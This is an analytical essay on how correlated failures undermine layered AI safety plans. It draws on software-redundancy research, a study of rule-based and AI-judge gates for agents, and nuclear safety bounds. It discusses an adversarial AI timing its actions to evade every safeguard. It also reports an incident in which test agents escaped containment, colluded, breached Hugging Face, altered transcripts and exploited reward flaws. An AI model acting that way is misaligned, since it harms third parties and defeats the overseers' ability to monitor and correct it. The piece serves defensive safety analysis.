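The pressure sensors fail together because they share a connection or a technician. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that parts can fail together even when they share nothing of that kind, just because some cases are harder than others.

They consider several programmers who write programs to the same specification without influencing one another. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on x. A difficult input has a high θ. If we pick two programs and an input at random, the probability that one given program fails is the mean of θ. Both fail with a probability equal to the mean of θ², because the two programs are independent once the input is fixed. The mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance, so

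probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give. Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the 0.6 condition is more likely, and so is tails on the other coin.

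They prove that the programs fail independently only if θ is the same for all inputs, apart from inputs that have no chance of occurring. They think this is unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate doesn't make the failures independent, because the departure from independence depends on how much the difficulty varies between inputs. Littlewood gives the example of aircraft control software. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect conditions, so two teams that never speak to each other are both more likely to make mistakes in the code for the landing.

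The effect can be large. In one calculation, Eckhardt and Lee assume that some inputs are harder than others, that the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and that the programs decide by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it takes seventeen. They chose the range of difficulty for illustration because there were no data to estimate it from.

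The result is an average over many pairs of programs, so it may not hold for a particular pair. Two programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. Developers can also try to make the parts different, so that the cases that are hard for one are easy for another. Littlewood shows that if they succeed, the parts may do better than under independence. In the coin example, suppose one coin has probability 0.4 of tails whenever the other has 0.6, and the reverse. Both then land tails with probability 0.24. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, likewise argue that dependence rules out multiplying the failure probabilities but doesn't make diverse backups useless.

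The combined plan depends partly on whether the failures that are hard for monitoring to catch are also hard for control procedures and containment to handle. These safeguards work in different ways, so many of their hard cases may well differ. But a system with greater general capability could be harder for all three to handle.

### The running example in two worlds

Suppose we are in one of two worlds and don't know which. In the easy world, which has probability 0.8, persistence holds more often than not and the safeguards are fairly good. In the hard world, which has probability 0.2, persistence always fails and every safeguard misses 90% of failures. The parts are independent within each world. These figures are illustrative, like those in the original example.

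| Part | Easy world | Hard world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification holds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Training that instils it holds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Persistence holds | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Monitoring misses | 0.184 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Control procedures miss | 0.328 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Containment misses | 0.614 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Every average is the same as in the running example. The averages for the alignment components weight the easy world by 0.8 and the hard world by 0.2. A miss rate applies only when alignment has failed, so its average weights each world by its share of those failures. Alignment fails with probability 0.58 in the easy world and with certainty in the hard world. The easy world therefore contributes 0.8 × 0.58, or 46.4 percentage points, to the 66.4% probability that alignment fails, and the hard world contributes the other 20.

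The risk of catastrophe is the sum of two terms:

easy world: 0.8 × 0.58 × 0.184 × 0.328 × 0.614 ≈ 1.7%

hard world: 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 14.6%

The total is 16.3%, compared with 9.3% under independence, and 89% of it is in the hard world. Alignment fails as often as before, so the whole increase comes from safeguards missing the same failures, which raises their joint miss rate from 14% to about 25%.

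A developer who measured each part separately, over a fair sample of both worlds, would get the figures in the last column and calculate a risk of 9.3%. To find the error, the developer would need to know how often the safeguards miss together, which more precise measurements of each part would not show.

### What an improvement is worth in each world

The next table shows how much risk falls per unit of improvement when the improvement works in only one of the worlds. The figures already account for the probability of being in that world.

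| Part | Independent parts | Improvement in the easy world | Improvement in the hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct specification | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Training that instils it | 0.067 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Persistence in new situations | 0.078 | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| Monitoring | 0.232 | 0.093 | 0.162 |
| Control procedures | 0.186 | 0.053 | 0.162 |
| Containment | 0.133 | 0.028 | 0.162 |

The value of better specification falls by almost three quarters, from 0.059 to 0.016, even if it works in both worlds. It can make a difference only in the easy world, because in the hard world persistence fails and alignment fails with it, however good the specification is. In the easy world, the safeguards together already miss less than 4% of failures. Training loses value for the same reason.

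A given increase in persistence would reduce the risk about five times as much in the hard world as in the easy one, even though the hard world is only a quarter as likely. Raising persistence from 0 to 0.1 in the hard world would cut the risk by 0.8 percentage points, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 in the easy world would cut the risk by less than 0.2 points.

Progress on persistence in the hard world would also restore the value of the other alignment components, because each component of a chain is worth more when the others are stronger. If persistence there rose from 0 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 16.3% to 12.2%, and the importance of specification would rise from 0.016 to 0.067, slightly above its value under independence. Research on specification may therefore look unpromising mainly because other parts of the chain are still missing.

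The three safeguards are equally valuable in the hard world because they are equally weak there. The earlier advice to add a point to the strongest safeguard depended on monitoring being stronger than the others, which in this example is true only in the easy world.

Where an improvement works matters more than how much it raises a part's average performance. Suppose one project would cut monitoring's miss rate in the easy world from 18.4% to 8.4%, while another would cut it in the hard world from 90% to 80%. The first would lower the average miss rate from 40% to 33%, and the second only to 37%. Comparing averages would therefore favor the first project, even though it lowers the risk by 0.9 points and the second lowers it by 1.6.

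Improvements may cost more in the hard world. If a one-point improvement in monitoring costs more than about 1.7 times as much there as in the easy world, the money is better spent in the easy world. For persistence, the threshold is almost five times.

The comparison also depends on how likely the hard world is. If everything within each world stays the same, a point on monitoring is worth more in the hard world when that world's probability is above about 13%. For persistence, the threshold is about 5%. Catastrophe is so much more likely in the hard world that it contains more than half of the total risk even at a probability of 3%. Someone who puts the hard world's probability at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% may therefore agree about where most of the danger is but disagree about which safeguard research to fund.

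### Why the Birnbaum calculation no longer gives one answer

Miziuła and Navarro show that definitions of Birnbaum importance that agree for independent parts can give different values for dependent ones. In one of their examples, two parts in series each work half the time, with a particular form of positive dependence between them. The derivative gives each part an importance of 0.44, but comparing a perfect part with a failed one gives 0.5.

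The derivative describes a slight improvement that leaves the pattern of dependence unchanged, whereas in the comparison we suppose that we could make one part perfect or broken without learning anything about the other.

In the two-world example, the difficulty shows up as soon as we ask what it is worth to lower monitoring's average miss rate by one percentage point, from 40% to 39%. Under independence the answer was 0.23 points of risk. Now it depends on how the improvement comes about:

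| How monitoring's average miss rate falls by one point | Fall in risk |
|---|---|
| The improvement works only in the easy world | 0.13 points |
| The miss rate falls by the same number of points in both worlds | 0.26 points |
| The miss rate falls by the same proportion in both worlds | 0.41 points |
| The improvement works only in the hard world | 0.54 points |

The highest answer is four times the lowest, even though the average miss rate is 39% in every case. An analyst can use Birnbaum importance here by calculating it separately in each world, where the parts are independent, and then checking which worlds an improvement affects.

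Dependence can even reverse the ranking of parts by importance. Miziuła and Navarro examine a network with two routes from left to right, each made up of two parts, and a fifth part that links the midpoints of the routes. If the parts are independent and each works half the time, the link has an importance of 0.125 and each of the other parts 0.375. If the first part of each route instead almost always works or fails together with the second part of the other route, the link's importance rises to about 0.5 and that of each other part falls to about 0.25. This is because both routes are then often broken, but the link can join the working part of one to the working part of the other.

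### An opponent that chooses when to act

The analysis so far has assumed, as Eckhardt and Lee do, that the safeguards face inputs that arrive at random. Some critics object that this is the wrong model for a misaligned AI system, because an intelligent adversary can make unrelated weaknesses coincide. Unlike pumps and sensors, which don't plan, a capable system might look for the circumstances in which every safeguard is weak and act only then.

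The objection is serious even if the safeguards' weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose each of three safeguards independently fails in one situation out of ten. All three then fail together in one situation out of 1,000, so an accident at a random time would almost always meet at least one working safeguard. But a system that could recognise such a situation and wait for it would get past all three, raising the joint miss rate from 0.1% to close to 100%.

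A common reply is that the system may lack information about which safeguards its developers use or where they are weak, and may be unable to get it without raising an alarm. Some safeguards also limit what the system can do, which leaves it less able to search for weaknesses in the others.

We can test this reply on the original running example by pessimistically assuming that a misaligned system always gets past a safeguard it fully understands and gets past the others at their usual miss rates.

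| What the system fully understands | Joint miss rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.14 | 9.3% |
| Monitoring | 0.35 | 23.2% |
| Control procedures and containment | 0.4 | 26.6% |
| Monitoring and control procedures | 0.7 | 46.5% |
| All three safeguards | 1 | 66.4% |

The reply is right that safeguards can keep some of their value against an intelligent opponent. A single safeguard that the system doesn't understand still lowers the risk from 66.4% to 26.6% if that safeguard is monitoring, or to 46.5% if it is containment. But the reply doesn't justify the figure of 9.3%, which holds only if the system understands none of the safeguards. The reply also depends on secrecy, and developers publish at least general accounts of their safeguards.

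Given this objection, developers ought to measure the joint miss rate by testing all the safeguards at once against a single opponent. Testing each safeguard against a separate opponent and multiplying the results would leave out the advantage an opponent gains by choosing a moment when all the safeguards are weak. The combined test gives a better estimate, but only for opponents about as capable as the one in the test.

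Someone who finds the objection convincing can also build it into the hard world by assuming that the system there is capable enough to find any weakness the safeguards share. All three miss rates in that world become 1, and the risk rises to 21.7%. Making shared weaknesses rarer would not reduce risk there, because the system would find those that remain. Only removing them all or making alignment hold would help. Each added point of persistence in the hard world would reduce risk by 0.11 points, compared with 0.08 before, so the objection strengthens the case for alignment research that works there.

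## How independent are real safety measures?

Safety measures of the same kind often miss the same cases, so multiplying their miss rates can greatly overstate how much protection they give together. In one direct test of safeguards for AI agents, measures that worked in different ways were much closer to independent, although nobody in that test was searching for weaknesses they shared. Doubts about independence predate AI safety and began with ordinary computer programs.

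### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and accepts the majority answer. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and explains that cost long confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

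In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

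Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that. A program from the University of Virginia failed in 323 cases, and one from the University of California, Irvine failed in 936, including all 323 of those. The Irvine program would therefore have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

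The shared errors were often subtle. A programmer can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The omission made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, and all 37 were among the 231. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some cases are harder than others for everyone.

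Adding two backup programs and taking a vote still made failures about 17 times rarer. Groups of three programs failed in 0.004% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed in only about 0.0001% of cases.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students argued that a more disciplined process would have changed the result. They objected that the programmers were students who followed no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification allowed little diversity. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had published no evidence of more reliable programs from their own experiments, which had also used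 students. They added that a longer specification reduces diversity if its extra pages tell programmers which algorithms to use.

The two sides also counted different things. The critics looked for identical faults in the code and found few. Their experiment with six programs had only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system compares outputs, not faults. In their own data, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, had made programs fail on the same input. Only a count of coincident failures can test independence, and the critics had published none. Likewise, listing different known flaws for monitoring and containment does not show that the two fail independently.

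Knight and Leveson report that a later NASA project with 20 programs from four universities also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. This is fairly strong support, because the project used a development process close to the one the critics favoured and one of the critics was on the team. The project's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains why experience with hardware is a poor guide to software. Hardware parts that wear out separately can make excellent backups for one another, but software fails because of design faults.

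In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the original critics. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they had studied, and thought that using more programs might still achieve a required level of reliability. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code reports, language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program.

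### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques share their weaknesses in the same way. They examine seven techniques and seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Two of the techniques are human feedback and debate, described earlier. The other five are:

- AI feedback, in which another model rates outputs according to written principles
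- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system
- representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and the developers then train those systems on the combined result
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals

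The table gives their verdicts. "Yes" means that the condition threatens the technique.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback and weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost of safety | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
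| Systems learn early to pretend to be aligned | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | no | no | unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Systems generalise dangerously from alignment training | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

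Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current training methods, but five of the seven conditions threaten all three. If any one of those five held, a developer who used all three techniques might have no working backup. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only one condition, dangerous generalisation, threatens both.

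Iterated amplification and Scientist AI differ from the techniques in common use, but they are expensive, so developers may not adopt them. The table may also understate the risks of iterated amplification. Dung and Mai rate the technique there as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they say in the text that the AI systems working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude.

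The different weaknesses of two techniques are useful only if a developer can apply both to the same system. Most developers now teach a model its main abilities first and align it afterwards, whereas debate and iterated amplification assume that a model is aligned as it learns those abilities. Scientist AI would require a new design. Dung and Mai suggest that developers could still keep an incompatible technique in reserve and switch to it if the current approach ran into trouble. This protects against problems that people notice in time, but it does not catch a failure in a system that is already running.

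Dung and Mai published this analysis in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. It is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It identifies conditions under which techniques might fail together but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are. Suppose two techniques always fail when a shared condition holds, and otherwise each fails independently 10% of the time. If the condition has a 1% chance of holding, the chance that both fail is about 2%. If it has a 20% chance, the chance that both fail is about 21%. The table would contain the same two entries in both cases.

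The analysis also treats the techniques as backups for one another, so it applies only where they do the same job. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from a misaligned system. They expect those measures to be promising additions because the measures work so differently from the techniques they analyze, but they do not test this.

### Fixed rules and AI judges

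The clearest measurement of safeguards comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which studies AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running commands or changing files. Developers often place gates between an agent and its tools, and an action goes ahead only if the gates allow it. Yang compared a gate made of 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in an action's text, with four AI models that each read the action and gave a verdict. The test set contained 1,119 actions with known correct answers, including 560 that the gates should have blocked.

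The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. But when two judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% of the actions got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang expresses such results as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, each as reliable as the average gate in the group, that would give the observed joint miss rate. The formula is

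n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the gates' separate miss rates. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added only about a third of a layer. For the rules and the judge, g is 0.119 and n is about 2.1. A value slightly above two means that they missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

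The judges could refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. Referrals count as catches in the figures above and as misses in the next table. Counting them as misses is right if nobody is available to review the action.

| Gates | Joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 4.8% to 9.5% | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from the same developer | 5.7% | 1.46 |
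| All four judges | 3.4% | 1.65 |
| Rules and any one judge | 1.3% to 2.5% | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.4% | 2.77 |

The rules combined with a single judge missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges combined. Using judges from different companies helped little. When Yang added a judge from a third company, each pair it formed with one of the other four was equivalent to only 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to this shared difficulty, depending on the method of calculation, and concludes that the data are not enough to determine the true share or explain the rest.

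The result matters for the combined plan if several safeguards rely on AI judges. We can write the joint miss rate of two safeguards as

joint miss rate = m₁ · m₂ˢ

where m₁ is the lower of the two miss rates. If s is 1, the safeguards are independent. If s is 0, the better safeguard misses only cases that the other one misses too, and the other adds nothing. Yang's pairs of judges had values of s between 0.08 and 0.33, and the pairs of rules and a judge had values between 0.86 and 1.10.

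In the running example, monitoring misses 40% of alignment failures and control procedures miss 50%, so 20% get past both if the two are independent. If both relied on AI judges that overlapped as much as Yang's, between 32% and 38% would get past both. With containment still independent, the risk of catastrophe would be between 14.8% and 17.6%, instead of 9.3%. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured this overlap for safeguards against a misaligned system.

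### Why accuracy alone does not show what a layer adds

On average, the judges missed 13.3% of the dangerous actions when Yang counted referrals as misses, and the rules missed 13.9%. Despite these similar rates, adding the rules to a group of three judges helped more than adding a fourth judge. Yang tested both additions on each of the four possible groups of three. Over the four trials, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. An action could count more than once because the trials overlapped.

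Making a gate more accurate may not help it catch actions that other safeguards miss. Adding rules for cloud computing to a rule-based gate cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no action that a group of three judges had missed. Every judge had already caught almost all of the newly caught actions. In the same four trials, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but caught nine that the judges had missed.

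As in the two-world example, the change in a safeguard's average miss rate was a poor guide to how much the improvement helped. The extra rules did not change the joint miss rate, but the Birnbaum importance from the independent model would have given them a positive value.

How a developer counts referrals can also change the apparent value of a gate. One judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches, and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Yang found that the choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that referred the most actions. A cautious judge is useful if people review its referrals in time. If they don't, its low miss rate overstates the protection it provides.

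### How far the measurement extends

Yang's result is encouraging for plans that mix different kinds of safeguards, but it does not establish that those safeguards are independent. For the rules and one of the judges, the data fit both a moderate tendency to miss different actions and a strong tendency to miss the same ones. The actions also came from test sets written for the purpose rather than from agents at work. The project that built the rules also wrote most of the test cases and added some of the rules in response to those cases.

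The rules did much worse on unfamiliar cases. In one group of tests, drawn mainly from cloud computing and related fields that the rules did not target, they missed 53% of dangerous actions, which limits the value of their independence as a backup. Yang had found that the rules combined with a judge clearly beat pairs of judges on more familiar cases, but this advantage largely disappeared on the unfamiliar ones.

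A test set from another team was harder still, and every gate missed most of the dangerous actions. On this set, s for the rules and a judge was between 0.43 and 0.49, about midway between complete overlap and independence. This resembles the hard world of the running example, where the safeguards are weak at the same time. A value of s measured on easy cases may therefore be too optimistic for hard ones.

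No opponent adapted to the gates during the test, and Yang warns that two equivalent layers do not amount to protection against an attacker who targets the cases both gates miss. An earlier study that Yang cites did use an adaptive opponent. It examined seven defences, all protecting the same model, against prompts meant to make the model break its rules. Every pair that the researchers could measure tended to fail together, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 (0 means no correlation and 1 means identical failures), a range similar to that for Yang's pairs of judges.

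Yang also cites two studies of errors in language models generally. One found that models from different companies agreed in most cases where both were wrong. The other found that models were worse at overseeing one another when they shared more errors. A developer who uses one model to monitor another therefore has reason to choose a monitor that makes different errors, even if a more similar model scores slightly better on its own.

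### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike test sets, a real incident can show how several safeguards come to fail at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and then began to contain it.

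OpenAI deliberately ran the tests without the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking and without its automatic review of actions, so that it could measure what the models could do at their best. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". The company maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the missing safeguards were probably good ones, but their miss rate in these tests was still 100% because they were switched off.

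The containment failed because the test environment relied on an internal service for software packages, and a previously unknown flaw in that service opened a way to the internet. Many agents used the same service, so it also undermined the barriers between them. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation were in contact with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

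Monitoring worked better than the response to it. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After another alarm on 5 July, the company shut down the affected service, withdrew the agents' credentials and made several repairs. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In the terms of the running example, the monitoring safeguard depends on both noticing a problem and responding to it, and it failed at the response.

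The records that monitoring depends on were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though the changes were small and affected only parts of the transcripts. If a monitor and a human reviewer both relied on such a record, they would share a weakness, no matter how different their methods were.

One misjudgement could explain several of these failures. OpenAI had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and it appears to have underestimated what the models would attempt and achieve.

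| Failure | Would underestimating the models explain it? |
|---|---|
| The tests ran without the usual filters and reviews, leaving containment to carry most of the load | largely |
| Many agents that should have been isolated used the same internal service | largely |
| Staff let the evaluation continue after the June alarm | partly |
| The service contained unknown flaws | no |
| Training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment | no |

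Another possible explanation for the decision in June is that information did not reach the right people. OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the contact between agents in early July. Either poor communication or an underestimate of the danger could have led to the decision, and both may have contributed. The service would have had the same flaws whatever the company believed about its models, but the company might have put a second barrier behind it if it had expected a more capable opponent. The underestimate is therefore a plausible common cause of the weak safeguards, though not of every failure.

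In the running example, switching off monitoring and control procedures together leaves only containment and raises the joint miss rate from 14% to 70%. If one alignment failure in ten surfaces during tests run this way, the risk of catastrophe rises from 9.3% to 13.0%, and more than a third of the total comes from the tests. A developer who measured safeguards only in public products would leave out the risk from these tests.

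Alignment failed as well. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it lay outside their task of solving test problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This looks like a specification failure, because the developers rewarded behaviour they did not want.

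The alignment failure may be connected to the earlier containment failure. OpenAI states that it trained the agents of its internal research model, which drove most of the incident, while agents already had unintended access to the internet and to one another. If agents earned rewards by using that access, the gap in containment contributed to their learning the wrong behaviour. The combined plan omits this link because it treats containment only as a backup for alignment. If weak containment during training lowered the chance that training instils the specification from 0.7 to 0.6, the probability that alignment holds would fall from 0.336 to 0.288. The risk would rise from 9.3% to 10.0%, even if containment after training worked as well as the plan assumes.

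The two investigations provide limited evidence about causes. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The team did not check OpenAI's account, which is the main source for the missed alarms and the missing safeguards. We also can't estimate a joint miss rate from a single incident, because there is no count of how often the same safeguards faced a similar danger and at least one of them worked.

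## Can a combined plan be defended without assuming independence?

Developers can defend a combined plan without assuming that its parts fail independently, as long as one part has a credible chance of never failing. Littlewood and Rushby proved this for pairs of safety systems in which either system can prevent an accident. Their proof assumes that we know how good each part is, so anyone who is unsure about both parts for the same reason has to add to the estimated risk to account for that. Alignment is a poor candidate for the part that might never fail, and a very simple safeguard is a better one.

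### The two systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. It is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

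Assessors could not just multiply the failure rates of two such systems. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), by an official British study group, calls claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they rest on complete independence between different software systems. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, tells inspectors to be wary of safety cases that combine small reductions in risk from several weak computer systems, and to credit such a group with roughly a tenfold reduction at most. The safeguards in the running example, with a joint miss rate of 14%, would fall just within that limit.

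Littlewood and Rushby describe the simple system by the probability that it is imperfect, rather than by a failure rate. A perfect system, in their sense, may have harmless faults but never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs.

### Why the probabilities multiply

Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Then

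probability that both systems fail on a random demand ≤ pA · pB

The proof takes three steps:

1. An accident requires both systems to fail on the same demand. A perfect system never fails, so an accident requires that the complex system fail and that the simple system be imperfect.
2. An imperfect system might still work on this particular demand. Ignoring that possibility can only make the estimate too high. The probability of an accident is therefore at most the probability that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect.
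3. The simple system is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and it stays that way for every demand. Learning that it is imperfect gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this demand. The probability of both is therefore pA times pB.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the third step with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One urn holds all possible demands, and its black balls are those on which the complex system fails. The other holds all the designs that engineers might have produced for the simple system, and its black balls are the flawed ones. If we draw one ball from each urn, the colour of one doesn't affect the colour of the other, so we can multiply the probabilities of drawing black. We can't multiply the two systems' failure rates in this way, because both systems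 face the same demand, which may be hard for both.

The bound holds even if the failures overlap completely. Suppose the complex system fails on 1% of demands, and the simple system has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail on exactly the same demands. The probability that both fail is then 0.1%, which equals pA × pB (0.01 × 0.1). The simple system's average failure rate is also 0.1%, so multiplying the two systems' failure rates gives 0.001%, a hundredth of the true probability.

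If Sizewell B's primary system fails once in 1,000 demands and its secondary system has a 1% chance (an illustrative figure) of having a design flaw, both fail at most once in 100,000 demands. This calculation ignores worn-out hardware and applies only to demands that both systems can handle. A minister told Parliament in 1989 that the secondary system would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989), so the reactor would have only its primary system for the rarest faults.

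Littlewood and Rushby count a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification as evidence that the program is perfect. Such a proof should lower an assessor's estimate of pB, but not to zero, because the specification may be wrong.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Even if we know a coin is fair, we can't predict the next toss. If we also don't know whether it is fair, we can reduce that second uncertainty by tossing it many times. The proof deals only with the first kind of uncertainty, because it treats pA and pB as known numbers.

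Real assessors have to estimate both, and their doubts about one may be connected to their doubts about the other. For example, if the complex system fails a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the reactor needed, and then trust the simple system less as well. Doubts of this kind add a covariance term:

average of pA · pB = (average of pA) · (average of pB) + covariance

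The covariance is positive if pA and pB tend to be high together. We can calculate it for the two-world example by treating alignment as the possibly perfect part and the three safeguards together as the complex system.

| | Easy world (probability 0.8) | Hard world (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards miss (pA) | 0.0371 | 0.729 | 0.1755 |
| Alignment fails (pB) | 0.58 | 1 | 0.664 |
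| Product | 0.022 | 0.729 | 0.163 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.1755 × 0.664, or 11.7%. For two worlds, the covariance is the product of their probabilities and the two differences between them:

0.8 × 0.2 × (0.729 − 0.0371) × (1 − 0.58) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The total is 16.3%, the same risk as before. Multiplication gives the right answer within each world, so the extra 4.6 percentage points come entirely from not knowing which world we are in.

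### Bounds for assessors who know less

Few assessors could say how their doubts about two systems are related. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C that some shared mistake makes both systems useless. The bound then becomes

C + (1 − C) · pA · pB

They consider it plausible for a well-designed pair of systems to have C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100. The product of pA and pB is then also 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would only fall to about 1 in 100,000 because C would not change. Similarly, Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that the allowance for common causes, not the assessed rates of random failure, limited the reliability they could claim.

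C has to cover failures like one in 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and a faulty rule for choosing the healthier one left control with a computer that could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The same misjudgement therefore disabled both the fuel system and its backup alarm.

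Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, avoid estimating C by using only separate beliefs about each system. They multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the two systems fail together less than once in 10 million demands.

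The average risk could still be much higher, because the two 5% doubts might be about the same possibility, in which both systems are useless. These beliefs therefore guarantee only that the average risk is below about 5%. This bound falls to 1 in 100,000 if the assessor is also certain that pA is below 1 in 1,000 and pB is below 1 in 10. Ruling out the worst cases can therefore help more than improving the typical case.

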